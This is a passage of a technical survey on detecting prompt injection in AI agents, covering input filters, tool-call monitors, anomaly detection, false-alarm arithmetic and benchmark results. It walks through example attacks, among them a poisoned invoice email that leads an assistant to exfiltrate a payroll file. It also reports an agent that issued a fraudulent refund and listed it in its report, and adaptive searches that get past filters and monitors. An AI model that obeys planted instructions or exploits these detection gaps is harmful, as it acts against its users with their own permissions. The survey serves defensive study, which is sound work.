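# Detecting prompt injection in AI agents from their tool calls, anomalies and canary tokens

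## Prompt injection, tool calls and the places where a detector can look

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a language model. The attacker puts instructions into text that the model processes, and the model follows them as if they came from its user or operator. The attack matters most for AI agents, which are language models that call tools in a loop, using each result to choose the next call. An agent that follows a planted instruction can send mail, move money or delete files, where a chatbot would give a bad answer. The first detectors were classifiers that flagged suspicious text in incoming content. Newer ones monitor the agent's tool calls.

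### The agent loop and the way in

A tool call is a structured request to run a function. It has a name, such as `send_email`, and arguments, such as a recipient and a body. The model only writes the request; the program around the model runs the function. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm for the loop an agent follows, with defences added. Without those defences, the loop starts when the user gives a task and the model writes a tool call. The surrounding program runs the tool and adds the output to the text that the model reads next. The model then decides whether the task is complete and, if it isn't, writes another call.

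After a few rounds, the model's working text holds the operator's standing instructions, the user's request and everything the tools have returned, and nothing forces the model to treat tool output as mere data. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by planting instructions in content that the agent will read, so that the agent acts for someone other than its user. The attacker needs no password, because the agent carries out the attack with permissions it already has (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026). *Blocking at the Boundary*, the paper that makes this point, lists six places where attackers can plant content: tool results, tool descriptions, the agent's memory, its skills (packaged instructions for a kind of task), existing files, and new files that the attacker creates.

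Their threat model also assumes that the attacker cannot change the model, the tools, the permissions or the event record, and cannot call a tool directly. The case for watching tool calls depends on these limits, because they mean that any harm has to come through an action of the agent, however well the attacker disguises the text that caused it.

### One request, two runs

Take an office assistant with four tools: `search_email`, `read_email`, `search_files` and `send_email`. A user asks it to summarise the week's invoices. The trace, meaning the ordered record of one run with its messages, tool calls, arguments and results, looks like this on a normal day:

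1. The user asks for a summary of this week's invoices.
2. `search_email` (query "invoice", last seven days) returns three messages.
3. `read_email` (message 1) returns an invoice.
4. `read_email` (message 2) returns an invoice.
5. `read_email` (message 3) returns an invoice.
6. The assistant answers with a summary.

In another week an attacker has written the third message. The notes in italics mark the four places where a detector can look.

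1. The user asks for a summary of this week's invoices.
2. `search_email` (query "invoice", last seven days) returns three messages.
3. `read_email` (message 1) returns an invoice.
4. `read_email` (message 2) returns an invoice.
5. `read_email` (message 3) returns an invoice with planted instructions in it. *Content, before the model reads it.*
6. `search_files` (query "payroll") returns two files. *Sequence of calls, which from here on departs from the normal run.*
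7. `send_email` (an outside address, one payroll file attached). *Proposed call, before it runs.*
8. The mail server delivers the message. *Effects, afterwards.*
9. The assistant answers with a summary.

The user may get the same summary in both weeks and notice nothing, so a finished task doesn't show that the run was free of injection. Liu and colleagues produced attacks of this kind against two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. In a normal run of one refund-handling test, the agent issued two refunds and flagged another order as already refunded. In the attacked run, a tool result included an added claim that the earlier refund had bounced. The agent checked the order, amount and payee against genuine records, accepted the claim, and issued a third refund, of $3,612.59, for that order. It then listed that refund in an otherwise complete report.

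### What each place shows and hides

An input filter checks content before the model reads it. A classifier or a second model receives the text of message 3 and either flags it or lets it through. The filter has the full planted wording before the agent acts on it, so it can prevent the harm entirely. But it has no information about what the agent would do with the text. The agent might have ignored it, and plenty of honest business mail also contains instructions (pay by the 30th, use the new account number). The refund note is harder to flag because it made a false claim instead of giving an order, as a cruder attack would. Liu and colleagues object to screening at this point because the consequence may not yet be apparent. An attacker who can keep rewriting the text can also get past many filters.

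A runtime monitor checks what the agent does instead of the wording of what it reads. It is most useful just before a call runs, when the tool name and arguments are complete and the effect can still be prevented. *NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for agents that manage computer networks, treats the model's output as a proposal that the execution layer may run, block or replace with something safer. In the invoice example, the agent is asked for a summary but at step 7 proposes emailing a payroll file to an outside address, which most people would find suspicious without reading message 3.

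A tool call doesn't show why the agent made it. If the user had written "and send the payroll file to our accountant", the agent would have made the same `send_email` call legitimately. To tell the two cases apart, a monitor needs the user's request as well as the call, and often needs to know where the address came from. Liu and colleagues therefore give their checker the initial context, the recorded history and the pending action. They leave out the agent's written reasoning because runtimes record it inconsistently.

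They also limit which actions need a check. An action needs one if it can change another system or send information to another party, leaves a lasting change, or delivers a final result. Reading does not need one. In the poisoned run, only `send_email` and the final answer are checked. The payroll search is not checked separately, but it stays in the history that the checker receives one step later. Whether a call needs a check depends on its potential effect, not the tool's name, so a call to a tool with "read" in its name still needs one if it sends information out.

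The sequence of calls carries evidence that single calls lack. A search for payroll files and an outgoing email are each normal for some requests, but the pair is strange after three invoices in an assistant that usually reads and then answers. A detector can detect this from tool names alone, without reading any private text. It needs a description of normal runs to compare against, though, and an unusual request from the user looks strange in the same way. The refund attack would be hard to catch with this method because a third refund after two others fits the existing pattern. A detector that scores the run as it grows can halt it at step 6 or 7, but one that scores completed runs can only report the attack.

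The last place a detector can look is the effects of the agent's actions, such as a message in the outbox, an entry in the file-access log, a connection to an unfamiliar server, or the use of a canary token (a planted string, credential or file with no legitimate use). Systems other than the model record these effects, so the records don't depend on what the agent says it did. By then, though, the payroll file has already been sent. Detection at this stage can shorten an attack, for instance by prompting someone to revoke the agent's access before the next run, but it can prevent the first loss only if the system delays effects, as a mail server does when it queues outgoing messages for review. Effects that look like ordinary work, such as a wrong total in the summary, leave nothing unusual in these logs.

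### What the telemetry has to record

All of this depends on telemetry, the traces and system events that an operator collects from running agents. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, represents each operation as a span, a timed entry with named fields. In OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call*, an agent's run has one `invoke_agent` span, with a `chat` span beneath it for each call to the model and an `execute_tool` span for each tool call. OpenTelemetry's naming conventions for generative AI define the fields in *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* and *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*. The table applies these fields to the payroll email at step 7.

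| What a detector needs | Field | Requirement level | Value at step 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool name | `gen_ai.tool.name` | Recommended | `send_email` |
| Arguments | `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments` | Opt-in | Outside address, payroll file |
| Result | `gen_ai.tool.call.result` | Opt-in | Confirmation of sending |
| Source of content | `gen_ai.data_source.id` | Required if applicable | At best the mailbox, not message 3 |
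| Agent's identity | `gen_ai.agent.id` | Required if applicable | The assistant's identifier |
| Session | `gen_ai.conversation.id` | Required when available | Identifier of this conversation |

The opt-in entries matter most. Arguments and results can contain private data, so the instrumentation leaves them out by default, along with the prompts. With these defaults, the trace of the poisoned run would show that the assistant called `search_email`, `read_email` three times, `search_files` and `send_email`. That is enough to notice an odd sequence, but not to identify the recipient or the attachment, or to recover the planted text. For production systems, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content separately, with its own access controls, and putting only references on the spans, at least where volume or sensitivity is a concern.

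Even with everything switched on, the source of each piece of content is the least well recorded. The full field list, OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, includes retrieved documents, with an identifier and a relevance score for each, but no field links an argument in one call to the earlier result that supplied it, so a detector has to reconstruct that link from the text. Authorisation is also missing. TinyFish's *the otel genai spec has an implicit reader*, a critical commentary, notes that no field records whether policy permitted a call or a person approved it, and that the agent identifier names the software but not who set it to work.

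The conventions for AI traces are not settled. According to the software vendor TrueFoundry's *opentelemetry genai semantic conventions*, version 1.42.0 of the core conventions moved the AI definitions to their own repository, and OpenTelemetry's *Moved* confirms that nobody maintains the old page. Holloran (2026) reported on 4 December 2026, in *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry*, that everything in the new repository still had the status "Development", which means that field names can change. Vendors have adopted the conventions anyway. VS Code Copilot emits traces in this form, and Smith (2026) reported in October, in *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack*, that Anthropic had added trace export to its developer platform as a public beta.

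An exported trace also only records what has already happened, because a span closes when its operation ends. So a monitor meant to stop the payroll email has to be part of the code that runs the tools, where it gets the arguments directly, whatever the export settings are.

### Counting errors

Suppose the invoice assistant handles 1,010 requests in a month, and ten of those runs include a poisoned message. A detector gives one verdict per run and stops any run it flags before the harmful call. It flags eight of the ten poisoned runs and 20 of the 1,000 benign ones. (The numbers are invented, to fix the terms.)

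The false-positive rate is the share of benign items that the detector flags, here 20 in 1,000, or 2%. The false-negative rate is the share of malicious items it misses, here two in ten, or 20%. Precision is the share of alarms that are true, here eight in 28, or about 29%. Most alarms are therefore false, even though the detector clears 98% of benign runs.

Attack success rate is the share of attacks that reach their goal with the defence in place, which differs from the false-negative rate. If the agent ignores the planted text in one of the two missed runs and sends the file in the other, one attack in ten has succeeded, so the attack success rate is 10% while the false-negative rate is 20%. If the same detector raises alarms but doesn't stop the runs, and the agent obeys the planted text in five of the eight flagged runs, the false-negative rate is still 20% but six attacks in ten succeed.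 A low attack success rate can come from a good detector or from a model that seldom obeys planted text, and the rate alone doesn't show which.

A detector may give a verdict per message, per call or per run, and rates measured for one of these units do not apply to the others. Liu and colleagues' 479 pairs of attacked and benign runs contain 3,112 actions to check, roughly three per run. With three checks per run, a false-positive rate of 5% per action would interrupt about 14% of benign runs if errors are independent.

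The choice of benign test cases also affects the measured false-alarm rate. One defence that Shayoni and colleagues tested forbids the tool that changes network configuration. It cut unsafe actions to 5% of attack cases but also blocked every approved configuration change in the benchmark. In the 40 everyday scenarios, the right action is usually a harmless one, such as fetching logs, so a test on those alone would have shown almost no false alarms.

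### AgentDojo

Many studies of these defences use AgentDojo, a simulated office environment. Debenedetti and colleagues introduced it in *AgentDojo* (2024) with 97 realistic tasks and 629 security test cases; Bhagwatkar and colleagues count 949 cases in the version they used. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes an agent that works through tools in four settings (office workspace, banking, travel and Slack) and test cases that each pair a legitimate user task with an attacker's task. The environment places the attacker's text where untrusted data would naturally appear, such as the body of an email. When the run ends, fixed program code checks the state of the environment, for example whether an email went out or money moved, so no model has to judge the outcome. Researchers test a monitor by putting it between the agent and its tools, as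 *StepGuard* (2026) does, and measuring both attack success and how many user tasks the agent still completes. *AgentDojo* calls its own attacks and defences relatively simple. Bhagwatkar and colleagues also report flawed success metrics, bugs and weak attacks. Their filter, which rewrites tool output, reduced attack success on AgentDojo to zero, and they take this partly as a sign that the benchmark is too easy.

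Their results also show that an injection can fail even when it goes undetected. With no defence to flag injections, attacks on an agent running GPT-4o succeeded 57.7% of the time, and the model failed to carry out the rest.

AgentDojo studies often report benign utility instead of a false-positive rate. Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when no attack is present. In the same experiment, a standard injection classifier cut attack success to 8.0%, but benign utility fell from 83.0% to 41.5%. Benign utility only roughly indicates the false-positive rate, because an agent can sometimes finish a task despite a false alarm, and a filter that rewrites text can spoil a task without raising an alarm.

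## What theory predicts about false alarms and evasion

In the invoice example, about one run in a hundred contained an attack, and 29% of the alarms were true. Attacks on a working system are probably much rarer, and as they get rarer, precision falls even if the detector's error rates stay the same. Security researchers met this problem decades ago when they tried to detect break-ins from computer logs, and the same arithmetic applies to tool calls.

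### Precision when attacks are rare

Precision depends on the base rate b (the share of calls that are malicious), the detection rate d (the share of malicious calls that the detector flags, or one minus the false-negative rate) and the false-positive rate f. True alarms make up b × d of all calls and false alarms make up (1 − b) × f. By Bayes' theorem:

precision = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

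If a company's agents make one million tool calls a day, ten of them malicious, a monitor that detects 83% of malicious calls and flags 0.4% of benign ones will raise about 8 true alarms (10 × 0.83) and about 4,000 false ones (999,990 × 0.004). Its precision, the share of alarms that are true, is about 0.2%, or one in roughly 480. Gu-log (2026), an unofficial summary, gives these detection and false-alarm rates for the classifier in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, although the 83% comes from cases where the agent overstepped its task, not from injections.

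Catching more attacks would barely improve precision, which would be only 0.25% even with perfect detection. Cutting false positives tenfold would raise precision to 2%. For half the alarms to be true, the monitor could flag only about one benign call in 120,000. The table gives precision for a monitor that detects 83% of attacks.

| Malicious share of calls | f = 0.4% | f = 0.04% | f = 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|
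| 1 in 100 | 68% | 95% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 17% | 68% | 99% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.2% | 2% | 45% |

Even in the bottom left cell, an alarm raises the probability that a call is malicious about 200-fold (the ratio d/f), from one in 100,000 to about one in 500. A canary token avoids most of the problem because no legitimate task uses it, so f can be close to zero. But d can't exceed the chance that an attack touches the token.

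Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), applied this argument to a small computer installation. He assumed a million audit records and two intrusions a day, with each intrusion affecting about ten records. With a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, two-thirds of alarms are true if the detector catches every intrusion, and 58% are true if it catches 70% of them. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms are true even if it catches every intrusion. He concluded that an intrusion detector is limited more by its ability to suppress false alarms than by its ability to recognise attacks. In the published tests he compared, all the anomaly detectors had false-alarm rates at least ten times higher than his scenario allowed, while a few other detectors came close to the allowed rate.

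The base rate is the weak point in these calculations. Axelsson called his probabilities subjective, and the figure of ten malicious calls in a million is also an assumption. An agent that reads mail from strangers presumably faces more attacks than one that works only on internal files. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of how injection detectors perform on new kinds of attack, points out that the risk in deployment depends on the base rate, while miss rates and false-positive rates don't. Operators can therefore use error rates from a test if its cases resemble their own traffic, but they have to estimate the base rate for their own deployment.

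Many studies instead report AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen benign case. AUROC does not depend on the base rate. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tested one detector with an AUROC of 0.879. At a threshold meant to catch 80% of attacks, its precision was 7.6% when 2% of runs contained an attack, and a calculated 0.4% when 0.1% did. Another detector had a higher AUROC, 0.936, and its precision was 23.8% at the 2% rate, but it caught only 68% of attacks. The choice of benign runs affected precision as much as the base rate did, because these detectors raised more false alarms on benign runs that were hard to tell from attacks.

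High precision figures also need to be checked against the share of runs assumed to go wrong. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) estimates a precision of 60% for a model judge, assuming that 8.1% of runs go wrong. If only one run in 1,000 went wrong, the same error rates would give a precision of less than 2%.

### Errors over a session

Even if a monitor rarely blocks a benign call by mistake, the chance of a false block grows with the length of the run. If errors are independent, a benign run of n calls has at least one false block with probability 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ, where f is the false-positive rate per call. At a rate of 0.4%, that probability is 4% for ten calls, 33% for a hundred and 98% for a thousand. To keep it below 5% for hundred-call runs, the monitor would need a false-positive rate of about 0.05% per call.

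Errors within a run probably aren't independent. If a monitor misclassifies a company's own file server as an outside address, it will flag every call to that server. The average stays at 0.4 false blocks per hundred-call run, but they are concentrated in fewer runs. The share of runs with at least one false block could be from 0.4% to 40%, depending on how strongly the errors cluster.

Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* allows a loose check against practice. It cites one customer team's analysis, in which roughly 10% of session transcripts since mid-May 2026 included a denial by Claude Code's classifier. If each call had an independent 0.4% chance of being wrongly blocked, 10% of sessions of about 26 calls would include a false block. The observed 10% also includes correct denials, so the share of sessions with a false block must be lower.

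Input filters that read every tool result accumulate errors in the same way. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), a re-evaluation of injection detectors, therefore measures detection at a false-positive rate of 1% and, for one set of clean AgentDojo outputs, counts the share of tasks with at least one flagged output. Even 1% is high for long tasks. If errors are independent, a filter with that rate would raise at least one false alarm in 63% of tasks with a hundred tool results.

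Repetition also helps the attacker. If each attempt has a 17% chance of getting past the monitor, at least one of ten independent attempts gets past it 84% of the time. An operator can stop further attempts by acting on the first alarm, for example by revoking the agent's access. But when only one alarm in 480 is true, operators won't treat every alarm as an emergency.

### What an alarm costs

Whether 4,000 false alarms a day are acceptable depends on what happens after each one. If the monitor blocks the call and returns an error, and the agent tries another way, the false alarms add about 4,000 calls, or 0.4% of the day's traffic, and the monitor stops about eight attacks. If each alarm instead goes to an analyst who needs ten minutes to investigate it, the company needs about 670 hours of work a day, or more than 80 people on eight-hour shifts. Responding is worthwhile only if the harm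 that one true alarm prevents outweighs the burden of the 480 or so false alarms that come with it. This will often be true if the response is a retry, but if it means waking someone at night, it will be true only when the possible loss is very large.

If the user's task needs the exact call that the monitor blocks, however, the agent can't finish by retrying, and a person has to step in.

People also stop paying attention. Axelsson found no experiments on this with intrusion alarms, but he took research on power stations and paper mills to suggest that most operators lose faith in an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. Newer evidence comes from Claude Code, which used to ask by default before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which users stop looking closely at what they approve.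 Anthropic has since made auto mode, in which a classifier checks the agent's actions, the default for several types of subscription. Its announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. The gap is consistent with fatigue, but a plan also gives users more to disagree with, and most permission requests may be harmless.

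*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the dilemma for ordinary computer systems, where acting on every signal is costly but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. It proposes waiting-time policies for deciding how to respond. For agents, a comparable policy might block the first suspicious call automatically and alert a person only if more evidence builds up in the same run.

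### Anomaly detection on system calls

Monitoring what software does is much older than language models. A program must make a system call to the operating system to open a file or start another program, and a monitor can record these calls much as it records an agent's tool calls. In *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996) built an anomaly detector based on system calls. They reasoned that code on a disk does little harm until it runs, and that running programs damage a system through the system calls they make.

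Their detector first records which calls follow which within a short distance in a set of normal runs. It then counts the pairs in a new run that it has not seen before. The same method works on the invoice assistant, with a distance of up to three calls. The normal run has one `search_email` and three `read_email` calls. The poisoned run adds `search_files` and `send_email`, which gives twelve pairs within that distance. Six of them are new, and each includes an added call.

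Forrest and colleagues tested the method mainly on the mail program sendmail. They sent 112 artificial messages that covered as many normal variations as possible, and the resulting 1.5 million system calls reduced to about 1,500 database entries. In a run of 10,000 calls, almost no new patterns appeared after the first 3,000. During successful attacks on sendmail and a printing program, between 0.3% and 5.3% of pairs were unfamiliar. The researchers reported mismatch counts without setting an alarm threshold, so the experiment gives no false-positive rate. In *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls* (1998), Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji also collected normal behaviour from live use.

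The 1996 detector ignored the arguments of each call, so it could not tell one file from another. Forrest and colleagues expected it to miss attacks in which the program makes its usual calls, and intruders who work through another user's account.

Wagner and Soto (2002), in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, showed that an attacker can imitate normal behaviour to avoid detection. They assumed the attacker knows how the detector works, can approximate its database of normal sequences and has already taken control of the program unnoticed. Within a few hours, using their own search program, they found a version of a known attack whose sequence of system calls produced no mismatches. They tested one exploit against one program and one detector, and they checked the sequence against the database without running the modified attack on a protected machine. The result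 shows the risk is real but doesn't give an evasion rate. They advised designers to check arguments as well as call names, keep the database of normal behaviour as small and precise as possible, and test new detectors against attackers who adapt.

Sommer and Paxson (2010), in *Outside the Closed World*, asked why learned anomaly detectors for network traffic were so rarely deployed despite years of research. They argued that machine learning is better at recognising things similar to what it has seen than at finding meaningful exceptions, and that errors have far worse consequences in security than in applications such as product recommendation. Normal traffic also varies enormously, and good test data is scarce. A detector reports only that something is unusual, so the operator still has to work out whether it is an attack, a problem they called the semantic gap.

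### What carries over to tool calls

Forrest and colleagues relied on normal behaviour being stable, which is the part of their method least likely to carry over to agents. They attributed this stability to program code being mostly static, with system calls at fixed places. An agent chooses each call based on the text in its context, and two runs of the same request can differ. In a harmless week with four invoices instead of three, one in nine of the invoice assistant's pairs would be unfamiliar. A narrow assistant with a few tools may still be regular enough to profile. For a general coding agent, the operator has to either accept many false alarms or widen the definition of normal, which gives an attacker more behaviour to imitate.

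Imitation carries over to prompt injection, although precise imitation should be harder. Wagner and Soto's attacker controls the program and can make it issue any sequence of calls, while an attacker who plants text in an email influences the agent only indirectly and usually can't see the operator's normal traces. Precise imitation may also be unnecessary, as with the third refund in Liu and colleagues' test. Prompt injection also resembles an intruder using another user's account, because the agent acts with the user's own permissions.

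The advice to check arguments applies with even more force, because only the recipient and the attachment make `send_email` harmful in the poisoned run.

Agent monitoring has one advantage over the older work, because the user states the agent's task in words. A system-call monitor has no description of what the user wants from sendmail. A monitor for the invoice assistant can compare the outgoing payroll file with the request for a summary of invoices, and report the mismatch as the reason for the alarm. That narrows the semantic gap, so Sommer and Paxson's pessimism may not fully apply. The benefit depends on how specific the request is, since "Summarise this week's invoices" rules out most calls but "deal with my inbox" rules out very few.

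### The case for watching actions, and its limit

An attacker can word a planted message in an unlimited number of ways, including as a false statement with no instruction in it, and an input filter has to recognise all of them. The invoice assistant has only four tools, and only `send_email` can send a file out. However the attacker words the third message, the payroll file has to leave through that tool, as long as the attacker can't call the tools directly or tamper with the monitor. A rule against all email to outside addresses would stop every attack of this kind, including ones nobody has thought of yet. This is the best theoretical reason to watch actions, and Forrest and colleagues made essentially the same argument about system calls.

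The argument holds only if an agent's actions include its final answer. Wagner and Soto noted that a compromised program can do some harm without making any system calls, by computing wrong results. An agent can likewise give its user a false total in that answer, and a monitor that ignores the answer would miss it.

A blanket rule would also block a user who wants to email a file to an accountant. To allow that email and stop the attacker's, the monitor needs evidence that differs between the two. If the tool name, arguments, request and history are all the same, any detector must flag the harmful call as often as the legitimate one. On such calls the detection rate d equals the false-alarm rate f, so even with a better classifier, an alarm gives the operator no information about whether the call is harmful.

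False alarms can also arise when the user's task and the attacker's goal share only some steps. *The Window Is in the Reasoning* (2026) examined judges that look ahead at how an agent's run might continue. In AgentDojo's Slack setting, some of their false alarms came from continuations in which the agent read every channel, which was both required by the user's task and the first step of the attacker's goal. At that point, it is impossible to tell from the calls alone which goal the agent is pursuing.

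With more evidence, a monitor can distinguish some cases that look alike. For example, if it records where an email address came from, it can distinguish an address in the user's request from one in a stranger's message. The refund attack is harder to detect, because exposing its one false claim would have required checking the payment records.

### Whether layers multiply

Filters and monitors use different evidence, so combining them can catch more attacks, but the benefit depends on how often both miss the same ones. Suppose a filter misses 10% of attacks and a monitor misses 17%. If the misses are independent, 1.7% of attacks get past both (0.10 × 0.17). If the misses overlap as much as possible, every attack that passes the filter also passes the monitor, so the combined miss rate is 10% and the monitor adds no protection. The combined rate is the filter's miss rate times the monitor's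 miss rate on the attacks that the filter missed. An operator needs to know that second rate and can't get it by testing each layer separately.

There are reasons to expect the filter and the monitor to miss some of the same attacks. A planted note that reads like an ordinary business message may pass the filter and also lead to a call that looks like ordinary business, as the refund note did. If the filter and the monitor's judge use the same underlying language model, they may make the same mistakes. Attackers who can test against both layers will keep the attacks that pass both, so an average over a fixed list of attacks is a poor guide to how often theirs will succeed. But a crude data theft in unusual wording might pass the filter and still be easy for the monitor to detect, so the misses could also overlap less than chance would predict.

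False alarms add up when either layer can block. If errors are independent, a filter that flags 1% of benign tool results and a monitor that flags 0.4% of benign calls would together interrupt about three-quarters of benign runs of a hundred calls. Requiring two independent monitors to agree, each with the rates from the million-call example, would raise precision from 0.2% to about 30% but lower detection from 83% of attacks to 69%. Adding a second stage to Claude Code's classifier had a similar effect in practice. According to gu-log, it cut false positives from 8.5% to 0.4% of real tool calls but raised the share of overstepping actions missed from 6.6% to 17%.

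A combination of detectors can do worse than the better one alone. Axelsson listed this as an open question for intrusion detection in 2000, and Felicia and colleagues later measured a case. In their cascade, pattern-matching rules decided the high-confidence cases, and only uncertain steps went to a model judge. The cascade caught 75.9% of harmful runs and flagged 44.4% of clean ones, while the judge alone caught 95.4% and flagged 5.6%.

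## Experiments on filters that read incoming content

An input filter scores each tool result, such as message 3 of the invoice example, before the agent reads it. If the score is above a threshold, the program that runs the tools blocks the message, cuts out the suspicious part or raises an alarm. A higher threshold causes fewer false alarms but lets more attacks through. On lists of known attacks, the best filters make few errors of either kind, but attackers who can test their text on a filter and revise it usually get past.

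### How a filter reaches its verdict

Many filters are small classifiers. Their developers take a compact language model such as BERT, which reads text but doesn't write it, and train it further on ordinary text and known injections until it scores the injections higher. Other filters are large general-purpose models prompted to look for injections. *PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) prompts an off-the-shelf model such as GPT-4.1 to report whether a tool result contains an injected instruction and, if so, to copy it out. A program then finds the copied words in the original text, allowing for differences in spacing and punctuation, and deletes them before the agent receives the text.

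Either kind would probably catch a crude version of message 3, with a line in capitals that orders the assistant to ignore its user. A polite version is harder to catch. Suppose the message ends with a request to send the payroll file to the company's accountant, at an outside address. If the user asked only for a summary of invoices, the request is an injection. If the user asked the assistant to send the accountant whatever she needs this week, and she wrote the message, the request is part of the job. A filter that reads only the message gives it the same score in both cases, so it gets one of them wrong at any threshold.

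In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, Kale and Vishwanath (2026) count planted text as an injection if it would give the agent a task the user never set, so the label depends on the user's request as well as the text's wording. A developer can include that request in a prompted filter's input, which can help the filter spot an instruction to send a file when the user only asked for a summary. A vague request is of little help to either a filter or a monitor.

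### Low error rates on fixed attacks

Shi and colleagues tested PromptArmor on AgentDojo with four attack templates from the benchmark. With GPT-4.1 as the filter, PromptArmor flagged 0.56% of clean tool results and missed 0.13% of poisoned ones, and attack success fell from 54.5% to zero. Agents finished more user tasks under attack than they did with no defence (72.0% against 64.3%), because the filter deletes the planted text and the agent continues the task. In the same test, a small classifier from the security company Protect AI flagged 28.4% of clean results and missed 22.0% of poisoned ones. A normal run of the invoice assistant has four tool results, so if errors are independent, Protect AI's classifier would raise at least one false alarm in about 74% of such runs, and PromptArmor in about 2%.

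A filter's accuracy depends heavily on its model and prompt. GPT-3.5 missed 60% of poisoned results at first and 16% after Shi and colleagues added a definition of prompt injection to its prompt, but its false-positive rate rose from 0.06% to 11%. The smallest model they tried, with 0.6 billion parameters, flagged 63% of clean results. When they let it reason before answering, it missed 76% of the attacks. A 32-billion-parameter model from the same family made almost no errors either way.

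Shi and colleagues also tested PromptArmor against attacks revised to beat it. AgentVigil, a program that evolves attack templates, used feedback from the protected agents to produce new ones, and the researchers kept the five best. These succeeded 0.34% of the time against PromptArmor, which detected most of the attacks. But the templates were also weaker, succeeding 37% of the time against undefended agents, compared with 70% for templates evolved against those agents. The researchers conclude that PromptArmor is robust against strong adaptive attacks, which seems too generous, because the test shows only that one search method failed to beat it.

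The fixed attacks may also be too easy. Bhagwatkar and colleagues cut attack success on AgentDojo to zero using a text-rewriting filter with no special training, just a plain prompt that includes the user's task. Benign utility was 74% with the filter and 83% without it, though the uncertainty on each figure is more than five points. They found other problems in the benchmarks. The same filter left attack success at 16% on Agent Security Bench, partly because that benchmark counts any call to an attacker's tool as a success, even if the tool does something harmless. InjecAgent uses tool results fixed in advance, so researchers can't use it to measure whether a defence prevents the agent from finishing its work. Bhagwatkar and colleagues propose testing defences in stages, first against standard attacks, then subtler ones, then attacks that a model keeps revising against the defence.

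### Attackers who revise their text

The strongest evidence against filters comes from such a test. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences. Some were filters, and others relied on prompts, extra training or, like MELON and DataSentinel, a hidden test. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences. Nasr and colleagues chose the attack they expected to work best against each defence, and their success rate exceeded 90% against most of them.

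The experiment tested four filters on 80 AgentDojo scenarios. Three are small classifiers based on BERT: Protect AI's, Meta's PromptGuard and the research model PIGuard. The fourth, Model Armor, is a proprietary Google product. The attacker used an automated search of up to 800 queries per scenario and saw the filter's score and verdict after each query. An attack counted as successful if the agent carried out the attacker's task, whether or not it also finished the user's.

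| Filter | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Median queries to success | Search, GPT-5 Mini | Benign utility, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 75% | 74% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 81% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 56% | 59% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 49% | 39% |

The model behind the agent affects these results as much as the filter does. GPT-5 Mini resisted every fixed attack without help, and the search beat it less often. (The 81% for Protect AI isn't comparable with the 75% for no filter, because the researchers left out tasks in which the classifier had removed the very secret the attacker wanted.)

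Nasr and colleagues report benign utility for these filters instead of false-positive rates, so the last column shows only roughly how much false alarms disrupt ordinary work. PromptGuard has little effect on ordinary work but rarely stops the fixed attack. PIGuard stops the fixed attack completely and resists the search better than the other three filters, but agents that use it finish only about half as many tasks as they would without it. Nasr and colleagues doubt that PIGuard would keep its partial resistance at a threshold with an acceptable false-alarm rate.

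The researchers gave the attacker many advantages. They argue that security tests should assume an attacker who knows the defence's design and has plenty of computing power, because the aim is to learn whether the defence can fail, not how much effort that takes. Someone who emails a poisoned invoice to a company usually can't see the filter's score or send 800 versions unnoticed. But the median successful search needed only 21 to 46 queries, and an attacker with a copy of the same filter could run much of the search on their own computer.

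Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls but didn't know whether a defence was active. On the 29 scenarios used in both the contest and the automated search, at least one participant succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69%. The comparison favours the participants, because many of them worked on each scenario and the search had one run. Most individual submissions failed. Against PromptGuard, for example, 24% of submissions worked when the agent used Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 1% when it used GPT-5 Mini.

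### A filter that blocked 95% of the original attacks

Nasr and colleagues used attacks made for a test. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) started from injections that a deployed browser agent had encountered on real websites between September 2025 and September 2026. They rewrote the surrounding pages to protect privacy, left the injections unchanged and made a copy of each page without the injection. Together with material from an earlier benchmark, this produced 38,675 pairs of pages that differ only in the injection.

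They then trained a small filter, BrowseSafe-Guard, on these pairs. For an attacked page x⁺ and its clean copy x⁻, training minimises

½ [BCE(f(x⁺), 1) + BCE(f(x⁻), 0)] + λ softplus(m − f(x⁺) + f(x⁻))

f is the filter's score. BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is a standard penalty for wrong classifications, and softplus is a smooth version of max(0, x). The last term, weighted by λ, pushes the attacked page's score above that of its clean copy by at least the margin m. Since the two pages share their topic, layout and harmless instructions, the filter can't lower that term by learning what attacked pages are usually about.

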